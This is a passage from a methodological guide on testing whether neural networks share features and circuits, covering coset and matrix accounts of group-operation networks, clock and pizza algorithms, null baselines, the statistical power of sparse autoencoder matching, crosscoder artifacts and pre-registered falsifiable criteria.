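If the first reordering moves the object to place 4 and the second moves the contents of place 4 to place 1, the numbers cancel and the neuron outputs zero. If the second moves the contents of place 2 to place 1 instead, the neuron receives 2 + 2 = 4 and fires, so the object cannot have reached place 1. A neuron cannot output a negative number, so it also outputs zero when the sum is −4, and the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect that case. With enough neurons for all 25 combinations of object and place, the network can identify the answer. This is called the coset account because the reorderings that put a given object in a given place form a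 set called a coset.

Both accounts fit most of the same evidence:

| Observation | Matrix account | Coset account |
|---|---|---|
| The output scores follow the traces of a few matrix families | The network computes those traces | The network counts cosets that contain both ab and c, and the count correlates with the trace |
| The weights concentrate on a few matrix families | The weights store the matrices | Values that are constant on cosets concentrate on a few families too |
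| Deleting these weights destroys performance | They hold the matrices | They hold the cosets |
| Each input gives a neuron only a few distinct values | Not predicted | Predicted |

The first row shows why the output could not settle the dispute. For one of the matrix families that the networks learned most often, the trace is the number of objects that ab and c put in the same place, minus one. A network that multiplies matrices would therefore give each answer the same score as a network that counts matching places.

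The choice of account also changes how many circuits the networks appear to share. Stander and colleagues found that neurons tied to the same kind of coset could concentrate on one matrix family in one training run and on a different family in another. These are two circuits under the matrix account but one under the coset account.

### Which test could separate them

Stander and colleagues tested the coset account by changing the networks. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution to the neurons reduced accuracy to 0%, but reversing both signs left it at 100%, since the two numbers still cancelled. The networks' predictions improved when neurons output the absolute value of a negative input instead of zero. They argue that the matrix account does not predict this.

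Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, ran the same interventions on a network for which they knew the coset account could not hold, and the effects were in the same direction. Passing these interventions is therefore only weak evidence for the coset account, although failing them could have been strong evidence against it. A network known to violate an explanation is a useful null for any such test.

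They then proposed a more demanding test, which turns each explanation into a guarantee about the network's accuracy:

1. Build an idealized network that works exactly as the explanation claims.
2. For each pair of inputs, calculate how far its score for the correct answer exceeds its score for any other.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones.
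4. Count the pairs for which the margin in step 2 is larger than the limit in step 3. The real network must answer all of these correctly.

Running the network on every input would also establish the network's accuracy, so an explanation gets credit only if it gives a good guarantee with less computation. A false explanation cannot produce a false guarantee, because the gap in step 3 would be too large.

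Wu and colleagues applied this test to 100 networks trained on reorderings of five objects. The coset account gave a guaranteed minimum accuracy of 0% for every network. They could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix account either, which had left the neurons' nonlinear step unexplained. In their own account, which combines the two, the matrices permute a small set of vectors, such as the corners of a tetrahedron, and each neuron uses a pair of these vectors. This account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks and took about a third as much computing time as a full check.

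For about half of the networks, their account gave a guarantee of 0%. Many of these networks deviated from it in specific ways, such as leaving out some of the pairs of vectors. A guarantee of 0% is not strong evidence against an explanation, because the researchers had to make pessimistic assumptions about whatever it left unspecified. The test therefore does not refute the coset account, which correctly describes a property of the neurons. All 100 networks had the properties that both earlier groups observed, so those properties are much better candidates for universality than the complete circuit.

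The combined account also explains why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned one matrix family much more often than another of the same dimension. The smallest set of vectors has 5 members for the common family and 10 for the rarer one, so complete circuits need at least 25 (5²) and 100 (10²) neurons, respectively. Across all the families, the smaller this set, the more often networks learned the family. The account is therefore more useful for studying universality than a list of recurring circuits, because it predicts which ones will recur.

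### The clock and the pizza

In modular addition, two algorithms can start from the same representation. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add numbers modulo 59, where the count returns to 0 after 58. Many of the networks represented the numbers as points on a circle. The "clock" algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers, as when 10 o'clock plus three hours gives 1 o'clock. This requires multiplying values from the two inputs, which attention can do.

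The "pizza" algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on a single line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. This needs no multiplication, but it works badly for numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle, whose midpoint is close to the centre. For one circle, the two algorithms give these scores to a candidate answer c:

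clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)),

where w is the angle between consecutive numbers. The extra factor in the pizza formula makes the score for the correct answer depend on the difference between a and b, which gives a test that can separate the algorithms. Zhong and colleagues grouped the inputs by this difference and compared the spread of correct-answer scores within groups with the overall spread. The ratio is near 0 if the difference determines the score and near 1 if it is irrelevant. It was 0.17 for a network without working attention and 0.85 for one with standard attention. For the network without attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores from each circle and the clock formula about 75%.

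Both networks answered correctly and arranged their numbers in circles, so neither accuracy nor matching features would have revealed the difference. When the team gradually increased the strength of attention, networks switched quite sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks needed more attention to switch. A universality study with a single architecture might have found only one of the algorithms. The circles were not universal either, since only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly had circular representations.

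*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks nevertheless use the same abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. Each group of neurons responds similarly to numbers at a regular spacing. In one pizza network, a group that responded strongly to a number also responded strongly to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it. Different groups have different spacings, and together they single out the answer.

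These findings are compatible, since networks can share an abstract algorithm and differ in how they carry it out. But almost any two networks will match if the description is abstract enough. All accurate networks share the algorithm "add the numbers and take the remainder", which only restates the task. Researchers who claim that networks share an algorithm should therefore name an observation that would rule it out in a network that still gets the right answers. For the clock algorithm, that observation is a dependence on a − b.

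### Nulls for circuits

Each of these four nulls removes a different explanation for an apparent match:

| Null | What the researcher does | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random edge sets | Scores random circuits with the same number of edges | Whether these edges matter more than others |
| Shuffled task | Repeats the search after breaking the link between prompt and answer | Whether the search finds a circuit for anything |
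| Untrained networks | Repeats the search on networks with random weights | Whether the architecture alone makes circuits similar |
| Resampled prompts | Repeats the search on new prompts of the same kind | How much circuits vary within one model |

Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random edge sets of the same size, and every circuit beat all 100. But they didn't require the random edges to connect, so a set may provide no path from the prompt to the output, which makes it easy to beat. A stricter null would use connected sets with as many edges in each layer as the circuit has.

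The same comparison is useful for necessity tests. Corrupting the circuit reduced accuracy to 0% in 69 of the 75 cases and to at most 0.44% in the rest, but corrupting a large enough random set might also break the model. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite Shi and colleagues (2024), among others, as finding that many published circuits fail strict statistical tests of sufficiency and necessity together.

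How to shuffle a task depends on what the search optimizes. If the search selects edges that help the model give the correct answer, the researcher can pair each prompt with the answer to another. ACDC instead selects edges that preserve the model's own output, so shuffling the answers would change nothing. For ACDC, she could use pairs of prompts that both lack the repeated sequence. It would then find edges that carry any difference between two prompts, whatever the task.

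A circuit for another real task is also a useful comparison. Merullo and colleagues (2024) found that the circuits for two different tasks in GPT-2 Medium shared about 78% of their attention heads. So if two models' circuits for the same task shared 78% of their kinds of head, that might show only that both models have the same general-purpose heads.

An untrained network cannot do the task, so accuracy is not a useful score. Researchers can still measure how well a circuit reproduces the untrained network's output, and how much the circuits of two untrained networks overlap. Some edges, such as those from the last layer to the output, may pass the threshold in almost any network.

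To compare circuits from different models, a researcher also has to match their components, for instance by pairing heads that attend to similar tokens. The null must repeat this matching. Suppose that, after matching, circuits for the same task in two models share 40% of their edges and circuits for unrelated tasks in the two models share 20%, while circuits from repeated searches within either model share 50%. The formula for the seed ceiling then gives (40 − 20) / (50 − 20), or 67%.

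## Decide what a failed match shows

Repeated circuit searches in a single model often find different edges, so failing to find the same circuit in another model is weak evidence that the other model lacks it. The same is true of features. Suppose a researcher finds a latent in network A that responds to legal citations, but nothing in network B matches it better than the null baseline. Network B may lack the feature, or her search may have missed it.

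### How a search can miss a shared feature

| What went wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The SAE missed the feature | Another SAE on B finds it, or a simple classifier can detect it in B's activations |
| The feature sits in another layer | A search through B's other layers finds a match that beats the null for the wider search |
| One network splits the feature, or merges it with another | Several latents in B together fire where A's latent fires, or one latent in B fires there and in many other places |
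| The feature is spread over a subspace | No single latent in B matches, but a small group of directions in B predicts when A's latent fires |
| The basis is rotated | Nearly all decoder vectors fail at once, and a rotation fitted on other latents repairs this one |
| The test text rarely triggers it | A's latent fires only a few times, and the result changes with more text |
| The threshold is too strict | The best match misses the cut-off but is far ahead of both the second best and the null |

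A rotated basis is the easiest cause of a failed match to recognise, because it affects the whole dictionary. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, a single rotation made an SAE from one copy of a model work on another. Most other causes affect only some latents, so the researcher has to check case by case.

A strict threshold is harder to judge. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They paired the latents once by encoder vector and once by decoder vector. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the two pairings agreed on a latent's partner more often than its cosines reached 0.7:

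| Training tokens | Both pairings agree on the partner | Both cosines also reach 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

With a threshold of 0.7, a researcher would conclude that the smallest SAE shares almost no features with the reference, although both were trained on activations from the same layer of the same network. The usual quality checks would reveal little of this problem, because the smaller SAEs reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the reference.

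Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. In one example pair with an average cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, the small SAE's latent responded to medical words, and its partner responded to mathematical expressions, code and lists. The agreement on partners may also have a trivial cause. Two of the three example pairs in the paper have the same position number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from independent weights. They probably shared their starting weights, which would inflate both columns.

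### A miss is weaker evidence than a match

Suppose the researcher thinks it equally likely that B has the feature or lacks it. If B has it, she finds a match 42% of the time, the rate at which latents reappeared across two seeds in Pythia-160M. If B lacks it, she still gets a false match 2% of the time.

If 200 such searches covered 100 features that B has and 100 that it lacks, they would find 42 genuine matches and 2 false ones, so after a match the probability that B has the feature is 42/44, or 95%. They would find no match for 58 features that B has and 98 that it lacks, so after a failed match the probability is still 58/156, or 37%.

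For other starting beliefs, the researcher can use odds. If p is the power of the search (the chance that it finds a shared feature) and f is its false-match rate, a miss multiplies the odds that the feature is shared by

(1 − p) / (1 − f),

which is 0.58/0.98, or 0.59, in this example. Someone who began at 80% (odds of 4 to 1) would still be at 70% after a miss.

Power changes the meaning of a miss much more than the meaning of a match. This table assumes an even prior and a false-match rate of 2%:

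| Power of the search | Probability after a match | Probability after a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 80% | 48% |
| 42% | 95% | 37% |
| 80% | 98% | 17% |
| 95% | 98% | 5% |

The first row is realistic, because three of the four SAE designs that Korznikov and colleagues tested on artificial data recovered only 7–9% of the planted features. When a tool misses that many features, a failed match is hardly evidence that the feature is absent.

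### Why more SAEs help less than expected

One remedy is to train more SAEs on B and search again. If each search had an independent 42% chance of finding a shared feature, the chance that five searches all missed it would be about 7%.

But the chance of being found differs greatly between features. Suppose 40% of shared features have a 95% chance of turning up in each search, and the other 60% have a one in 15 chance. The average is still 42%. After the first miss, the feature, if it is shared, is probably one that is hard to find, and another similar search will probably miss it too. Five misses now lower the probability that the feature is shared only to 32%.

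Real SAEs behave more like the second case. In the GPT-2 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, a latent reappeared in 75% of the other SAEs on average. If every latent had a 75% chance of reappearing in each new SAE, training five more would leave only 0.1% of latents unmatched. But about 10% of latents reappeared in at most 5% of the SAEs, so five more would leave at least 7% unmatched.

Longer training doesn't remove these unstable latents either. Their share fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

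Trying new seeds only helps find features that were missed because of the seed. Searches that share a layer, a text sample and an SAE design will tend to miss the same features, so changing one of these is likely to be more informative than changing the seed again. For example, SAEs with a sparsity penalty had under 1% unstable latents in the same GPT-2 layer, compared with 5–12% for TopK SAEs, though the SAEs with a sparsity penalty reconstructed the activations less well.

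### When single latents vanish but their subspace returns

Gerasimov and colleagues also asked what happens to the features that unstable latents describe. Either the new SAE lacks the direction, or it divides the same region of activation space differently.

The main evidence comes from 96 GPT-2 SAEs trained on the same billion tokens in the same order, differing only in their starting weights. A latent counted as stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

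They then repeated the analysis on three language models, several layers, three dictionary sizes and five SAE designs. With TopK SAEs, the unstable share ranged from 0.5% in a late layer of Gemma-2 2B to 47% in a middle layer of Pythia-160M with the largest dictionary. A researcher therefore can't assume that her search has the same power as a search in another study.

Switching off unstable latents did little damage to GPT-2's predictions, so missing them does little to weaken a claim about what networks mostly do. But the test measured average damage over ordinary text, and a latent for a rare and dangerous topic could matter a great deal on the few tokens where it fires.

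Two findings suggest that unstable latents come from a shared region. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from their decoder vectors in one SAE worked almost as well on another. The main directions of one SAE's unstable latents also captured nearly as much of the variation among a second SAE's unstable latents as the second set's own main directions did.

But that region is large. The unstable latents occupied about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, measured by an entropy-based version of effective rank, compared with about 620 for equally many stable ones. A random subspace of 450 dimensions contains, on average, 59% of the squared length of any vector, so a subspace that large can recur much more easily than a single direction can.

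A small artificial example shows how the mechanism could work. The team planted 100 features in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 general features almost perfectly. The features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, roughly how often two random directions in a plane have a cosine of at least 0.7. Yet the SAEs learned similar subspaces for these features across seeds, clearly more similar than random subspaces.

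Two directions are enough to describe any point in a plane, and many pairs of directions do it equally well, so the training objective does not favor the 20 planted ones. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, as the data grow, SAEs trained on part of the data and on all of it end up with the same latents, but only under certain conditions, including that every best solution contains the same latents. The features in the plane appear to violate that condition, so more data probably would not help.

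The example proves that shared subspaces can produce unstable latents, but Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove these subspaces explain every unstable latent in GPT-2. When they ran the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed, even though automatic interpretability scores could still be high. So it is worth checking that a latent reappears in other SAEs trained on A before looking for it in B. If it doesn't reappear, its absence from B is nearly uninformative.

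### Shared features that look exclusive

Some methods are meant to find features that only one model has. One is the crosscoder, a single dictionary trained on the activations of two models at once. Each latent has one activation strength, shared by both models, but a separate decoder vector for each. If one of the two vectors shrinks to zero, researchers have taken the latent to be exclusive to the other model.

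Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, show that the usual sparsity penalty can produce this result for shared features. The penalty for each latent is

f × (length of the base model's vector + length of the chat model's vector),

and it can mislead in two ways.

A crosscoder's sparsity penalty can shrink a weak but real vector to zero, an effect called complete shrinkage. Suppose a latent fires with strength 1, and its feature has size 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model. If the penalty has a weight of 0.4, minimizing squared error plus penalty shortens each vector by 0.2, or to zero if it is shorter than that. The chat vector shrinks to 0.8 and the base vector to zero, so the shared feature looks exclusive to the chat model.

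In latent decoupling, the crosscoder uses two latents for one shared feature. A single latent with activation f and two decoder vectors of length 1 has a penalty of 2f. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent that fire on the same tokens have a penalty of f each, so their total is also 2f. The penalty therefore doesn't favour the single latent, which is the accurate description.

To detect these errors, the team took each supposedly chat-only latent and found the constant by which to multiply its chat vector to best explain the base model's activations. They divided that constant by the corresponding one for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. They calculated the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, to detect shrinkage, and for the part it reconstructed,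 to detect decoupling.

They applied this test to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The crosscoder with the usual penalty had 3,176 chat-only latents, most of which failed. A crosscoder that instead keeps only a fixed number of latents per batch of text largely avoided both errors, because it doesn't penalize vector length and because using two latents for one feature takes up two of that fixed number.

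A causal test supported the diagnosis. The team ran the chat model on the base model's activations, added sets of latents, and measured how much of the gap to the chat model's own predictions each set closed. In the second crosscoder, the half of the latents that looked most exclusive closed 50% of the gap on the first few words of a reply, and the other half closed 6%. In the first crosscoder, the half that looked more exclusive did no better than the rest. The experiment covered one layer of a small model, and the method can't tell a new feature from an old one that fires in new situations.

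Comparing unrelated models is harder. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary language model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its components. It did not find the clear split between shared latents and latents exclusive to each model that is usual when comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version. Without such a split, the number of exclusive latents depends heavily on the cutoff the researcher chooses.

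### What would make non-universality convincing

A claim that B lacks a feature needs a positive control: a test on a feature that both networks are known to have. If the method can't find that feature, its failure to find others is not evidence that B lacks them. In Plascencia (2026), *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, none of 200 SAEs recovered the full set of planted features. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the median best cosine with a true feature was 0.5–0.7, below the 0.95 criterion for recovery.

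The planted features should be as hard to find as the real ones. When Korznikov and colleagues made all their planted features equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real networks, it recovered 43%, mostly the most common ones. Someone who tested only equally common features would have estimated a power of nearly 100%. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) offers larger and more realistic artificial data with known features for tests like this.

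Artificial data leaves out much of what real networks do, so the researcher can also test the search on a copy of network A. She rotates the copy's activations, trains a new SAE on them and runs the entire search as if the copy were network B. The two networks share every feature by construction, so the match rate is the power of the search in the best case. She should report this rate separately for common and rare latents. She can then remove one feature's direction from the copy and check that the search finds no match for it.

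The search should also cover B's other layers and small groups of latents, with the null baseline repeated for each extension. The strongest further evidence is an intervention that works in one network and fails in the other after alignment.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* comes close to this standard. It compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, using a crosscoder that reserves 5% of its latents for each model. One latent reserved for Qwen controls how closely Qwen's answers follow the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Strengthening this latent across 30 prompts moved Qwen's answers strongly toward those positions but had almost no effect on Llama's. A separately trained linear map also failed to transfer the effect to Llama.

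The same paper includes a positive control for the alignment. Without using the crosscoder, the researchers found a direction that makes Llama sycophantic. When they translated it through the shared latents, it made Qwen sycophantic too. This supports the crosscoder's alignment, but not the separate linear map, which may be inaccurate for rare directions. That map needs its own control, using shared features that are equally rare.

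The paper also tested the method on 2,048 planted concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. Ordinary crosscoders learned these exclusive concepts later than the shared ones, so their bias can also hide real differences. Reserving latents for each model recovered more of the exclusive concepts but usually produced more false alarms, including shared concepts labelled exclusive. It also fixes the number of "exclusive" latents in advance, at 6,554 per model in the real comparison, so that number doesn't measure how much the models differ. The paper notes that most of these latents do not capture meaningful differences in behaviour. It limits its claim to how the models represent a concept, since Llama may well contain information about the Party's positions without having a matching direction for them.

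If the claim is that two networks share almost no features, the researcher needs an equivalence test. An ordinary test that finds no significant difference between the match rate and the null may just be too small to find one. In an equivalence test, she decides how large an excess over the null she would still call negligible, then checks that the upper confidence limit on the excess is below it. For a match rate m and a null rate f, each measured on n latents, the 95% limit is roughly

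(m − f) + 1.645 × √([m(1 − m) + f(1 − f)] / n).

Suppose 30 of 1,000 latents match across two networks and 20 of 1,000 match under the null. The excess is 1 percentage point, with an upper limit of about 2.2. If the seed ceiling is 42%, the ceiling correction gives at most 2.2/40, or about 5%, of features shared. If the ceiling is 10%, the limit is 2.2/8, or 27%, and the same data would be compatible with substantial overlap. These limits apply only to the two networks compared, and a claim about networks in general also has to allow for variation between networks.

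### When every failure has an excuse

A defender of universality can make the opposite mistake and explain away any failed match. They can say that the feature is in another layer, split across several latents, spread over a subspace, or too rare for the SAE to learn. All of these things happen, so each explanation can be reasonable, but someone who accepts them without testing them can never find evidence against universality.

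Extra searching also produces more false matches. If a search of one layer has a 2% chance of a false match, and the layers are independent, a search through all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B has a 41% chance (1 − 0.98²⁶). Even if the wider search found every shared feature, a match would raise a 50% prior only to 71%, compared with 95% for the single-layer search. The researcher can raise the threshold until the full search has a false-match rate of 2% again, but this lowers the search's power.

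An excuse for a failed match is worth considering if it makes a testable prediction. If the basis is rotated, a rotation fitted on other latents should also align this one. If the text was the problem, the match should appear on passages full of legal citations. If B splits the feature across several latents, a group of B's latents chosen on half the documents should predict A's latent on the other half better than an equally large group chosen the same way on mismatched text. If the prediction fails, the failed match counts against universality.

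If a match fails and a second comparison succeeds, the second result can also support a different claim. The subspace that recurs across SAEs trained on GPT-2 is evidence that they find the same region of activation space, but the unstable latents within it still count against the claim that they find the same latents.

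## Write the criteria down before the test

A researcher who decides how much a failed match counts only after seeing it can reach whichever verdict she likes. She can prevent this by writing down before the test which result would refute the claim.

### What a falsifiable claim contains

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that interpretability researchers too often rely on intuition and striking pictures instead of testing falsifiable claims. One of their examples is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's decision. Adebayo and colleagues found that many saliency methods drew nearly the same map after the network's weights were replaced with random ones, and that a simple edge detector often drew similar maps. The maps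 could therefore look right to people even when they didn't describe the network.

Leavitt and Morcos also strengthen a vague hypothesis step by step. Nobody can test whether neurons that respond to particular features are "the foundation" of how a network works, because it is unclear what the alternative would be. Researchers can test whether such neurons exist, but some may exist by chance. A better prediction is that accuracy will fall when researchers delete them. The strongest version predicts that accuracy will fall on images containing the feature, in proportion to how selective the deleted neuron was. It also includes a rival hypothesis that networks spread features over many neurons, in which case deleting a direction that combines those neurons should reduce accuracy more than deleting a single neuron.

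Universality claims can start out just as vague. "Networks converge on the same features" does not specify any test. "We will find matching features" will come true for any two networks, since every unit has a best match. A claim that can fail needs nine entries, shown here with an invented example:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Population of networks | Two language models, A and B, that different developers trained from scratch |
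| Unit | Latents of SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on the middle layer of each model |
| Sampling rule | 1,000 latents drawn at random from A's whole dictionary |
| Similarity measure | Highest correlation with any latent in B, over the same 10 million words |
| Threshold for a match | 0.7 |
| Nulls | Mismatched text, and an SAE trained on an untrained copy of B |
| Ceiling | A second SAE on A, with a new seed and the same settings |
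| Share required | More than half of the attainable excess, which is the distance from the higher null to the ceiling |
| Refuting result | The whole 95% interval lies below half |

The similarity measure needs especially exact wording. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three measures of agreement between SAE seeds: the average of each latent's best cosine, the share of latents whose best cosine exceeds 0.7, and Paulo and Belrose's rule, the strictest, in which the encoder and decoder must also match the same partner. All three ignore the sign of the cosine, so opposite vectors count as similar. A plan that says only "cosine above 0.7" would let the researcher choose among several rules later.

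### The four claims as testable sentences

The claim that some features recur across networks is hard to refute if the list of networks is open, because there is always another one to check. A claim about a fixed list can be refuted: "At least eight of these ten image classifiers contain a neuron that responds to drawn curves of one orientation and stops responding as the curve rotates away from it, and at most one of their ten untrained copies does." This claim is false if seven or fewer of the trained classifiers pass, or if two or more of the untrained copies do. The researcher should first check that her test detects the known curve detectors in InceptionV1.

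The claim that a given share of features recurs can be written as "Of 1,000 latents drawn at random from A's dictionary, the share with a match in B is more than halfway from the untrained rate to the seed ceiling." An interval for that share that lies entirely below the halfway point would refute the claim.

For geometry, she could write: "After one rotation is fitted on half of the matched pairs, the average cosine for the other half is more than halfway from the average for shuffled pairs to the average for two SAEs trained on the same network." The shuffled pairs need their own fitted rotation. The claim is false if each matched pair needs a different rotation.

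A circuit claim could be: "When the other heads carry corrupted activations, the attention heads in B that play the same roles as the heads in A's copying circuit restore at least 80% of B's accuracy. When only these heads are corrupted, B fails the task. Neither result holds for random sets of heads of the same size or for the heads of an unrelated circuit." *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that a falsifiable claim needs a stable causal unit, predictable effects of interventions and clear criteria for success. This example refers to the roles of heads instead of edges because repeated searches find different edges, which makes edges unstable units.

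Two networks can pass one of these tests and fail another. Kendiukhov aligned the gene vectors of scGPT and Geneformer using known pairs of corresponding genes, and the nearest vector was then the right gene 72% of the time. He also tried 19 methods of inferring the pairs, and none got more than 1% right, apart from a partial success that did not replicate. He concludes that the models share the shape of the space but not the position of each gene in it. If he had set out only to test "whether the models share structure", he could have reported either result as the answer.

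### Four pass marks and what happened to them

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann set four numerical pass marks before analysing a small transformer that tracks nested brackets. The marks apply to comparisons between the network and a specification, an explicit account of what the network computes. He applied them to that network and then to four others trained from different seeds.

| Pass mark | What it measures | Threshold | Analysed network | Four other seeds |
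|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Difference between predicted probabilities (KL divergence) | Below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | 0.00002–0.00019 (three pass) |
| Weights | Largest mean squared difference in any weight matrix, after alignment | Below 0.001 | 0 | 0.26–0.30 |
| Patch effects | Correlation between predicted and measured effects of changing one component | Above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52–0.69 |
| Ablation effects | Correlation between predicted and measured effects of deleting one component | Above 0.99 | 0.9997 | 0.52–0.69 |

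The analysed network could hardly have failed three of the four criteria. McCann had planned to write the algorithm by hand and compile it into weights, but the software was unavailable, so he used a slightly rewritten version of the trained network as the specification. The network's weights therefore matched the specification by construction.

The patch and ablation tests had a similar problem. McCann first predicted each component's effect with attribution patching, a quick estimate from the network's gradients. The correlation between predicted and measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59 across seeds. He then switched to integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along the path from one activation to the other. For a single component, that sum equals the measured effect apart from rounding, so a correlation near 1 shows only that the sum was computed correctly. McCann explains this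 and calls the three passes trivial.

The only real test of the analysed network was its behaviour, and the network failed at 1.74 times the threshold. McCann kept the threshold, reported the result as a near miss, and traced most of the error to how the network counts bracket depth.

The comparison across seeds was able to fail, and it failed. It amounts to three tests, because the patch and ablation tests used the same measurement. The correlations come from only ten components, so they are imprecise. For a correlation of 0.6, a rough 95% interval is about −0.05 to 0.89. The correlations are clearly below 0.99, but the data can't show how different the networks are.

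McCann suggests that a rotated basis explains these failures. This fits the failures in the weights better than those in the causal effects, because rotating the residual stream and adjusting the weights to match does not change how much deleting a given head raises the loss. The low correlations more likely arise because the networks divide the work differently among their components, or because the alignment paired the wrong heads.

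Unlike the criteria that were trivial to pass, the weight threshold may be too strict. Even the best alignment missed it by a factor of more than 260. McCann points out that many different weights can produce equivalent activations, so two networks that had learned the same algorithm might never pass.

Before a pass mark can support a verdict, the researcher needs to try it on something that should fail and something that should pass. For the first, McCann used a decoy, a version of the analysed network altered to confuse neighbouring bracket depths. Its behaviour score was 0.226, nearly a thousand times worse than the original's. The second could be a copy of the network with its heads reordered and its residual stream rotated. If the alignment can't recover that copy, its failure between networks trained from different seeds isn't evidence that they differ.

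The pass marks were still useful, because a missed pass mark is hard to explain away. McCann credits them with three of the project's main results, including the discovery that attribution patching had failed.

### A worked protocol

Suppose the researcher carries out the plan in the table of nine entries, with these invented results for her 1,000 latents from network A:

| Compared with | Latents with a match |
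|---|---|
| B, on mismatched text | 20 (2%) |
| An untrained copy of B | 90 (9%) |
| B | 310 (31%) |
| A second SAE on A | 420 (42%) |

The untrained rate is the higher of the two nulls, so it is the floor. The networks reach

(31 − 9) / (42 − 9) = 22/33, or 67%,

of the attainable excess. If f is the floor, c the ceiling, m the match rate between the networks and s the corrected share, the standard error of s is approximately

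√[V(m) + s²·V(c) + (1 − s)²·V(f)] / (c − f),

where V(x) = x(1 − x)/1,000 is the sampling variance of a rate x. This gives 0.055, so the 95% interval is 67% plus or minus 11 points, or 56% to 77%. The formula treats the three rates as independent. She used the same latents for all of them, so resampling whole latents would be more accurate and would probably give a slightly narrower interval.

The correction assumes that latents for features B lacks match at the untrained rate. This matters little here, since using the 2% floor instead would give 29/40, or 73%. Like any ceiling correction, it also assumes that an SAE finds shared features as reliably as other features.

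The most damaging assumption to get wrong is that the ceiling was measured at the same SAE settings as the match rate. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that about 64% of latents were stable across seeds at a sparsity setting of 64, 56% at 128 and almost none at 256. If she had taken a ceiling of 64% from a paper instead of measuring her own, the same matches would have given 22/55, or 40%, with an interval of about 34% to 46%, which would have refuted the claim by her own criterion.

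Here is how three rules that she might have set in advance would have judged the data. The last two columns show what to expect from a network that should fail and an SAE that should pass:

| Rule | A and B (31%) | New untrained network (about 9%) | New SAE on A (about 42%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least half of the latents match | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| The match rate is significantly above the 2% for mismatched text | Passes | Passes | Passes |
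| The whole interval for the corrected share is above 50% | Passes | Fails | Passes |

Two SAEs on the same network match only 42% of the time, so no pair of networks could be expected to meet the requirement that half of the latents match. The requirement to beat mismatched text is too easy, because an untrained network meets it. Only the rule for the corrected share separates the cases. The controls in the last two columns have to be new, because the network and SAE that set the floor and ceiling score exactly 0% and 100% by construction. Reusing them would repeat the problem with McCann's trivial passes.

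Under the corrected rule, an interval entirely below 50% refutes the claim, and one that includes 50% is inconclusive. She should estimate beforehand how often the test would be inconclusive. With 1,000 latents and a true share of 60%, the claim would pass a little under half the time.

The 56–77% interval accounts for the choice of latents but not the choice of networks, so the verdict applies only to A and B. Suppose she wants to make a claim about models of this kind and repeats the study on eight networks, which give 28 pairs, again averaging 67%. If the networks' individual contributions have a standard deviation of 10 points and the noise in each pair has one of 5.5 points, the formula for pairs that share networks gives a standard error of about 7 points. After adjusting for the small number of networks, the interval runs from just under 50% to 84%, so the result is now inconclusive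 even though the average is the same.

### What pre-registration has achieved so far

Pre-registration means recording the hypotheses, measures and decision rules, with a date, before collecting or analysing the data. It is common in medicine and psychology and rare in machine learning. It is useful partly because researchers have many defensible ways to analyse the same data. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to predict how widely social media posts would spread. Researchers could report either nearly 100% accuracy at predicting whether a post would get at least ten reposts, or a model that explained about 35% of the variance in the number of reposts.

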